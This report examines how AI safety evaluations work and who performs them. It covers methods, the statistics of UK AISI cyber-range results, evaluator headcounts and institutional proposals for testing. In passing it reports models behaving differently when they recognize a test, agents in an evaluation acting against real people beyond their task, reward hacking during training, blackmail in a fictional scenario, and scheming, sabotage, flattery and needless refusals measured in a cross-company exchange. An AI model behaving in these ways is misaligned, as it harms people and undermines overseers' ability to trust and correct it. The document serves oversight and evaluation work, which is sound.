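# Building the capacity to evaluate AI safety in government, industry and universities

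## What it takes to evaluate an AI model, and who does it

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what it can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The companies that train these models, usually called developers, test them before release and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes, non-profit groups, private firms and universities also test models they did not build. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, hold it back or restrict what the public can do with it. Governments use them to learn which new risks to prepare for.

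Evaluations come in three kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A behavior evaluation looks for conduct that nobody asked for, such as lying or taking actions outside the assigned task. A safeguard evaluation measures how well protections hold against someone trying to get past them. A model can look harmless in one kind of test and dangerous in another. For example, it may refuse every request to attack a network and still be able to attack one. Capability testers therefore need a version with the refusals switched off, while safeguard testers need the version that the public will get.

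Behavior is probably the hardest of the three to test, because a model that recognizes a test may act differently during it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that results are hard to extend beyond the specific settings of a test. He does not consider such tests worthless, however, because he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

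### The steps of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, described its method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from its first year. Evaluators first write down how the model could lead to a particular harm, including who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, and what the model would supply. This description shapes much of the later work. For instance, if the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them.

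Evaluators then design tasks that stand in for the harm, since testing the harm itself would often be dangerous. The cheapest format is a set of questions that software can grade. In an agent task, the model works through a longer problem with tools such as a command line. In red teaming, experts probe the model freely. The most expensive format is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, but it found uplift studies too slow to run in every field of concern.

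Once evaluators have tasks and access to the model, they try to bring out its best performance, a step known as elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model software tools, and sometimes train it further. They do this on practice tasks and keep the test tasks separate, because tuning on the test would overstate the model's ability. Evaluators more often underestimate that ability. A weak result may mean only that they did not try hard enough, and UK AISI did not claim to have come close to the most a determined attacker could achieve.

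A model can give different answers to the same task, so evaluators run each task several times. Scoring can be simple when the result is easy to check, such as whether the model retrieved a hidden piece of text from a computer. For open-ended answers, experts write a grading rubric, and a second language model applies it after evaluators have compared its grades with those of human graders.

A model's score means little without a comparison, usually with human performance. UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of shorter cyber tests. For the rest, it relied on experts' estimates of the time needed, which it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* could be too high or too low.

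The last step is the report, which should give the test conditions along with the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a study of outside testing, found that public reports often omit details needed to repeat the work. The International Network, a group of ten national and EU testing bodies, has tried to make practice more uniform. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the network's first guidance document, which covers the choice of objectives, elicitation, comparable settings and the keeping of logs.

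### A worked example: 3 successes in 10 attempts

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network on which UK AISI tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack. AISI says the network has about 20 machines and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

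A single success is enough to show that the model can finish the task. Ten attempts are a poor guide to how often it would. Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. The probability of exactly k successes in 10 is then

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of 10. The exact 95% interval contains the values of p that the result does not rule out. Its lower end is the value at which 3 or more successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is 6.7%. Its upper end is the value at which 3 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is 65%. The result therefore fits a model that succeeds once in fifteen attempts, and it also fits one that succeeds nearly two times in three. With 30 successes in 100 attempts the interval would shrink to between 21% and 40%.

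The width of the interval matters most when comparing models. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for 6 of 10 runs from 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts, gives p = 0.37). The newer version probably was better, but the stronger evidence is that it also solved a second simulated network, which its predecessor had failed to solve. Some evaluators now show the uncertainty beside the score. For example, a chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British institute and its American counterpart produced together, has 95% error bars.

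These intervals cover only chance variation, not the effect of the computing budget. UK AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using seven sets of tasks and, in most cases, budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially in fields including cybersecurity and mathematics. Newer models scored higher at the large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate the newest models' abilities the most. The gains varied considerably between sets of tasks, which makes it hard to correct a low-budget score afterwards.

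Newer models have since overtaken the April result. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved a harder simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With only 12 attempts, the interval for its true success rate still runs from 74% to 100%.

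Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of this test took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs at $168 come to about $2,000. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The skilled labor to build this test must have cost far more than the computing power to run it. The institute now needs a harder test if it wants to tell the strongest models apart.

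### The five inputs

An evaluator needs people, access to the model, computing power, time and the freedom to publish. Having more of one can partly make up for having less of another. For example, more computing power saves time by letting a team do more runs in parallel, but it cannot replace an expert, such as a virologist, who can tell whether an answer would help an attacker.

The people who run evaluations write the questions and also keep the tests from causing harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the bounds of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and assigned several teams to tighten internet access and monitor tests as they run. It resumed most of its evaluation work only around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous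 capabilities* (2026). Good test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Brundage and colleagues use "gray-box" for partial views of the model's workings, such as the reasoning text it produces before answering, and "white-box" for full access to its internal parameters and activity. They classify access to training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model without refusals separately, as "outside-the-box". The tests with disabled safeguards therefore required more than an ordinary customer's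 account, even though the testers may have only sent inputs and read outputs.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about how much access evaluators need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that black-box access is not enough in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum and argues that it yields direct evidence about the system under audit, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. A successful attack in a black-box test is solid evidence of ability, but good behavior is much weaker evidence because the tester cannot see whether the model recognized the test. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators often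 had only black-box access and rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals. Developers hold this information and decide who sees it, so outside evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

Broader studies need more computing power. The $168 run was one attempt at one task. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues had six models attempt 398 tasks ten times each, or nearly 24,000 attempts, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Outside testers also face usage caps. According to Axios, they often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly exhaust its allowance.

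Such caps make short deadlines worse. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days (six calendar days) with OpenAI's Astra model before release. A voluntary standard among evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Under AISI's early timetable, automated tests alone take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. A test like the December one takes a median of 42.6 hours per run, so an evaluator can complete about three runs in six calendar days unless the developer allows many at once. For teams in this position, the French national institute recommends first settling which decision the result will inform, then starting with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

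Evaluators need freedom to publish their results, which is the requirement outsiders notice least. Their contracts with developers often limit this freedom. If a result stays confidential, the developer may use it to fix a problem, but customers and legislators cannot learn from it.

### Who evaluates, and how many they are

Developers' own teams do most of the testing that appears in public documents. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organizations behind them and finds that 68% were internal. This figure is a rough guide to how the work is divided, because it counts a quick test the same as a month-long study and leaves out any evaluation a company chose not to mention.

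Outside the companies, government institutes such as UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing center concentrate on risks that affect national security. Among the non-profits, METR is known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research for tests of deception, and SecureBio for biology. Commercial evaluators include EquiStamp and, since September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture, which is to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Universities mostly contribute published research and public tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists academic groups among the main providers of evaluations and gives HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, as an example. This academic work needs no confidential information, so it is easier to expand than testing before release.

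Few people evaluate AI models outside the companies that develop them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes specializing in frontier AI had "only a few hundred full-time employees." They based this on public information about the main organizations: roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI, and substantially fewer resources at the US center. The first three add up to roughly 140 to 170 people, so "a few hundred" leaves room for the US center and smaller groups. The estimate excludes the developers' own teams, which may well be larger.

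No newer headcount seems to have appeared. In autumn 2026 Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field consisted of a few dozen organizations worldwide. That count doesn't show how many people work in them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, writes that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety of every kind, 600 of them in technical roles. Both totals are rough and they differ in whom they include, but there are probably fewer than half as many outside evaluators as people working on AI safety overall.

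## The argument for building expertise in all three sectors at once

A sound judgment about a frontier model takes detailed access to the model, knowledge of the attackers who might use it, good tests, and a judge with no stake in the answer. Companies, governments and universities each have some of these and lack others. The case for building expertise in all three starts from that fact:

1. Developers hold the models, the training records and the computing power, but they judge their own products.
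2. Governments hold secret information about threats, the legal authority to act on a result and a public mandate. They lack the models, and they pay less than the companies do.
3. Universities supply test methods, open criticism and trained people. They rarely get access to a model before its release.
4. No sector can simply buy what it lacks from the others, because it takes expertise to judge what they supply.

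If all of this is true, each sector needs its own experts. Different authors defend different parts of the argument, and some parts have much better evidence than others.

### How well the premises hold up

According to Brundage and colleagues, self-assessment by developers has two weaknesses. A developer may be unable to foresee every risk of its own system, and it may have reasons not to search thoroughly. Even an honest team can fall into groupthink, and a team with a release date faces pressure to narrow its tests or approve a model early. Brundage and colleagues cite outside tests by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. We can't tell whether the developers would have found the same problems on their own.

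California's government received similar advice. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group led by scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment how the state should govern generative AI. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends an approach of "trust but verify". The group argues that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new and spreading this fast. In its view, third parties add scale, because thousands of people are willing to test models, and diversity, because people from other places and disciplines notice what a company's staff overlook. They also add independence, provided they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

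These reasons apply unevenly to different kinds of outside testing. Thousands of volunteers can probe a model that is already public, but a confidential test before release involves only a handful of people. Of these reasons, only independence clearly supports having outsiders test a model before release, and the California report defines independence strictly. It classes contractors hired by a developer as "second-party" evaluators, so much of the testing that companies call external would not count as independent.

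Two of the three main historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues discuss concern companies that knew more than they disclosed. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Tobacco companies ran campaigns to cast doubt on the harms of smoking, which their own research had confirmed. These cases show that the public may not learn what a company's experts have found, though Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of the oil and tobacco companies.

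The same history supports building expertise in universities. Academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's internal ones, and researchers in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer without seeing the tobacco companies' files. However, those researchers could study smokers and the atmosphere directly. Nobody outside a developer can study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so academics usually criticize a frontier model only after the public has it.

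Governments' advantage in threat information will probably grow. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already leave details of chemical, biological and nuclear threat scenarios out of their publications to prevent misuse. An evaluator without a security clearance therefore has incomplete information about these threats. Brundage and colleagues also write that most governments have persistent trouble recruiting and keeping specialists, adapting quickly to new models and matching the pace of private companies.

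### Why "at once"

The argument for building expertise in all three sectors at once is that each depends on the others to make its own work useful. The earlier arguments alone would still allow a country to build up one sector first.

A government might require developers to submit their test results but employ nobody who has run such a test. If a developer reports that its model failed a task related to biological weapons, an official with no experience of elicitation cannot tell whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. Aviation shows the danger of relying on a company's own assessment. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to too much self-certification by the manufacturer and too much deference to it, at a time when commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

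A legal duty to undergo an audit also requires auditors. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, under a law that Kalkar and colleagues date to July 2026. If too few qualified auditors exist by then, developers will either miss the deadline or pay for superficial audits. But the duty can help to create the auditors, just as manufacturers' need for certificates led to independent laboratories for consumer products. The Illinois law leaves about a year and a half for this to happen. The dependency is therefore a stronger argument for planning the audit requirement and the supply of auditors together than for having both ready on the same day.

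Finally, auditors without access can examine only the public product. Besides granting permission, the company needs someone to prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, explain the logs and check that the test runs as intended. Even a wholly external evaluation therefore needs competent evaluators at the developer.

History offers some support for building expertise in one sector at a time instead. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found that public bodies in aviation, health care and several branches of cybersecurity first learned through continued access to companies' information, then wrote more standardized guidelines. Over time, private auditors took over some of the work. A government could follow the same order with AI and leave the private market for later.

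The reply is that those industries took decades, and that progress often followed disasters. The United States required drugs to be approved before sale only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. It tightened aviation standards after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. In AI, new models arrive every few months, so a country that waits for one sector to mature before starting on the next may always be testing the previous generation of models. I find this persuasive for government expertise, which takes years to build and which every other arrangement relies on.

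### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues asked who should audit advanced AI by comparing who audits other risky industries. They studied eight American regimes, which cover aircraft certification, medical devices and their software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defense contractors and power grids. They also studied the European regime for auditing large online platforms. The study does not cover reactor safety, drugs or cars.

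They rated each industry low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3) on seven factors and averaged the scores. Four of the factors make up what they call criticality: the possible harm to third parties, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information involved. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the skills and public attention. They also split every audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where criticality and market concentration were high. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

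From this pattern the paper derives a procedure for assigning an audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints should do it.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, and how many audits the industry will need. A large volume of less sensitive work favors private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

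Under the procedure, public bodies take part directly in AI tests that concern critical risks, need gray-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. A joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer might run such a test. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard black-box tests.

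The study records who does the auditing but, as it acknowledges, does not measure whether the auditing works. Some of its measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to judge public attention. The larger problem is that advanced AI's score depends on assumptions about its risks and its market. The score ranged from 1.7, just above securities ratings at 1.5, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity at 2.66. The procedure therefore cannot settle a dispute between people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Since 2024, models have completed entire simulated attacks in UK AISI's tests, which supports the upper part of the range, at least for cyber risk.

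The study barely covers universities. Its four types of auditor are public bodies, auditors appointed by public bodies, auditors chosen by the company, and the company's own staff. According to the study, academics could join the publicly appointed group without changing the results much. The study therefore strongly supports a mix of public and private expertise, but only weakly supports including universities as a separate sector.

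### How many people a public body would need

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body responsible for a generative AI industry the size of America's would need hundreds of auditing staff. For each comparison industry, they divided the number of public employees who audit it by the industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

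| American audit regime | Average score (1 to 3) | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities ratings | 1.5 | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |
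| Accounting | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |

The nuclear row is not very reliable because it divides a few dozen people by the revenue of a very small market, which inflates the result. The paper's appendix lists 36 staff and a market of $0.36 billion, or 100 people per billion dollars, but it uses a ratio of about 67. The aviation and medical-device rows are based on much larger numbers.

Revenue is a poor guide to the need for audits, as the authors concede. If the American industry's revenue quadrupled to $100 billion, the medical-device ratio would give about 650 people and the aviation ratio about 2,900. But the number of audits depends mainly on how many developers there are and how often they release models, and neither would necessarily quadruple as well.

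The paper's other estimate avoids this problem. Eleven people from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated the labor needed to audit one model. They expected that within one to three years, if the risks proved serious, four kinds of test would each take 10 to 100 people for a month: expert red teaming, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its wider social effects. A standard automated benchmark would take only a few people for a week.

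If five developers each release four major models a year, running four demanding tests on each of the 20 models would take 800 to 8,000 person-months, or roughly 70 to 670 full-time staff. "Hundreds" therefore still seems the right order of magnitude in late 2026, although it is based on only eleven respondents and better automation could lower it. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff at the start of the year, which is within the range. The US center had substantially fewer resources and was probably below it, even though most of the leading developers are American.

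### Three rival proposals

One alternative is to put the scarce experts in a single public body. If only a few hundred people outside the developers do this work, dividing them may leave every team too small for the hardest tests. A single body could keep classified information in one place and would have no clients to please, and if the market has few developers, the number of audits might be manageable. This proposal also explains why governments keep such a large role in nuclear power and aviation better than the three-sector view does. An accident in either industry harms people who never agreed to the risk and can set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

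Defenders of the three-sector view answer that a single body would have no backup. When UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in August 2026, other evaluators could continue. In a country with only one evaluator, outside testing of that kind would have stopped. Brundage and colleagues add that spreading the work makes politically motivated investigations less likely. A public body would also have to recruit from companies and universities, so it would still depend on them to train people. The proposal for a single body is most convincing for tests that use secret information about weapons, where few people can take part anyway, and much less so for the many everyday uses of AI, which no single agency could follow.

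Critics often understate the case for leaving testing to developers. Developers can test a model throughout its training, they know what went into it, and they can fix a fault the same day. They can examine the model's internals without a contract and keep confidential information inside the company. An outside team with a few days of access cannot match this. Europe relies on manufacturers' own declarations for many ordinary products, but it makes manufacturers keep technical records and holds them legally responsible. For high-risk products, it requires an accredited outside assessor. Kalkar and colleagues, who want more independent verification, accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough.

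This proposal best explains why most evaluation happens inside companies. Defenders of the three-sector view do not try to change that, but they object to leaving the final judgment to companies as well, and the history of the seat belt suggests why. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the American car industry opposed a requirement to fit belts, and the federal government imposed one only in 1968. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 American lives a year. The industry had the expertise to invent the belt, but it took a government requirement to put it in every new car. Outsiders can also crash-test a seat belt without the carmaker's records, whereas they can rarely check the internals of a frontier model without the developer's cooperation.

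The third proposal is a private market of government-licensed auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They argue that private auditors can pay higher salaries, hire faster and keep up with new technology more easily than agencies. An auditor with several clients can also compare developers and carry good practices from one to another. Many in the group work for organizations that test models or certify products, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their proposal has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization whose safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year. It also explains better than the other proposals how a shortage of evaluators might end, since firms train people when customers will pay for the work.

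Financial auditing shows the risk of relying on private auditors. Those at Enron and Wirecard failed to stop enormous frauds, and Brundage and colleagues connect such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would also have only a few large clients. AI evaluators also lack the mature standards that financial auditors have, and still disagree about basic methods. Stein and colleagues would accept an auditor chosen by the company only where people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure. Most dangerous-capability tests do not yet meet those conditions. A licensing agency also needs enough expertise to recognize a bad audit.

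Since Brundage and colleagues also reject a purely private system, the remaining disagreement is about how much testing a government should do itself. In a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated a mix of licensed verifiers and other mechanisms at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms. The survey measured opinion, and nobody has yet compared the systems in practice.

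### Duplicated effort

A common objection in all three rivals is that several teams will end up doing the same work. Whether this is wasteful depends on how similar their mistakes are. Suppose a developer's tests miss a certain danger 30% of the time, and an outside team's tests do too. If the misses are independent, both teams will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the outside team merely repeats the developer's tests, the figure stays close to 30%. One large team with the staff of both would have to get its miss rate below 9% to do better than two independent teams.

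Food safety relies on the same reasoning. Dairy farmers, processing plants and government inspectors test milk separately, with different methods and incentives, so that one may catch what another missed. The arrangement can still fail, as it did in 2008, when contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese infants in hospital.

The three-sector view can therefore justify testing the same danger in different ways, but not running the same test several times. Kalkar and colleagues recommend settling each body's responsibilities from the outset to avoid unnecessary duplication. Stein and colleagues propose one way to divide these responsibilities, which would work only if developers told outside evaluators which tests they had already run, and how.

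## Company testing teams, exchanged tests and hired testing firms

Developers' own teams can correct a model while it is still in training. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing the assigned task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

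### Teams inside the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first cyber evaluations to February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. By mid-2026 Anthropic was also measuring whether its models could find previously unknown software flaws. Its Alignment Science team studies behavior such as flattery, sabotage and evasion of oversight. OpenAI's in-house tests cover invented facts, scheming, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy first published in 2024, testers look for early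 signs of dangerous ability in fields such as biological weapons and cyberattack.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a written policy that connects test results to release decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests the company ran before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy. After those tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help to someone making weapons of mass destruction. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than Sonnet 4, although it had not shown that the danger was real. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

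None of the three companies seems to publish how many evaluators it has. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which gives some idea of how many staff a developer can reassign. Those engineers were not evaluators, but their number is comparable to the entire technical staff of UK AISI. Automated checks of Anthropic's training tasks were still flagging faults faster than staff could deal with them, so in April the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms.

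Each of the three companies sets the thresholds and runs the tests for models it profits from releasing. To address this conflict of interest, the companies commit to thresholds in advance, publish results and bring in outsiders. Anthropic writes that its partners provide an independent assessment and more varied tests than it could build alone. OpenAI (2026) describes independent testing as a way to validate its understanding of risks before release. But the developer chooses these outsiders and often pays them, and hired contractors do not count as independent under the California report's definition. A rival developer has the skill to test the model and no reason to judge it too favorably.

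### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house behavior tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both published their results on August 27, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

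Both teams ran their tests through the interface that ordinary software developers use. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have blocked the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves and may not hold for products such as ChatGPT, which add their own instructions and filters.

For its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude that does not refuse requests invent scenarios and play the user. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations, usually without seeing which model it was grading. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI relied more on fixed sets of prompts, including attacks that its human testers had developed against its own models.

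| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Keeping to the operator's instructions against a user's | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
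| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual questions without internet search | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". In its summary, it rated o3 and o4-mini at least as aligned as its own models, although o4-mini did worse than Claude on several measures in the largest test.

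Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models, and problems with Anthropic's tests support that warning. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and the software handled tools in a text format that OpenAI's models did not normally encounter. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues attribute to their own setup. The software also failed to preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. This probably handicapped o3 and o4-mini in a test of covert sabotage, in which Claude models succeeded more often. Anthropic could not test o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, because its software did not support the interface o3-pro required.

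OpenAI's tests were biased in the other direction, because its testers had found their attacks by probing OpenAI's models and then replayed the same prompts to Claude. A model can look robust against attacks designed for another model and still have weaknesses that nobody has tested for. OpenAI also found that its automated grader had made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for those mistakes.

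The exchange is much better evidence that certain behaviors exist than of how often they occur. For example, Anthropic reports that o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples in a fictional scenario, compared with 1% for o4-mini. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with Claude's, but they do show that o3 was capable of blackmail.

The exchange also came too late to influence a release, because every model tested was already on the market and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared. The companies used the findings to improve later models and their own tests. OpenAI valued being tested on unusual scenarios that its own staff had not prioritized.

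No second exchange of this kind seems to have been published by early December 2026. Bowman and colleagues had expected such exchanges to stay a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organizing and require familiarity with the other company's models. They thought that publishing test materials would reach more evaluators with less effort, and Anthropic was releasing several of its own. OpenAI wanted more standardized testing software and thought the British and American government institutes could help provide it. In August 2026 Anthropic built a simulated test from details that OpenAI had published about its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

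### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a narrower way to share what they learn. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers flaws that would let someone defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

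A company that discovers a new jailbreak can therefore warn its rivals before attackers use it on their models. Members could also share a worrying evaluation result under the agreement, but the agreement is not a joint testing program, and competition law makes companies wary of sharing more. The Forum publishes few details of what members exchange, so the public cannot easily judge how well the agreement works. Neither Anthropic's July 2026 account of the breaches described below nor OpenAI's August account mentions the Forum, although a fault in one testing firm's systems had affected several Forum members.

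### Hired testing firms

Developers also buy tests from specialist companies. Irregular, founded in Tel Aviv in 2023 as Pattern Labs, sets up simulated networks and measures how well models can attack them. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. It has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* (2026), citing CNBC. It is therefore larger than Apollo Research and probably similar in size to METR.

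Vals AI sells tests of how well models perform professional work, such as legal and financial analysis, and keeps some test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Irregular's funding suggests that investors expect demand for commercial testing to grow. But a customer choosing a model for office work will buy different tests than a developer checking whether its model can attack a network, so growth in the market does not necessarily add people who can evaluate the most dangerous capabilities.

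Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) describes a typical evaluation as at least thousands of simulations, usually completed in 48 to 72 hours. The firm tests the model due for release alongside at least one older model, and varies the conditions to represent different attackers. A small setup error can therefore affect several models and many runs before anyone notices.

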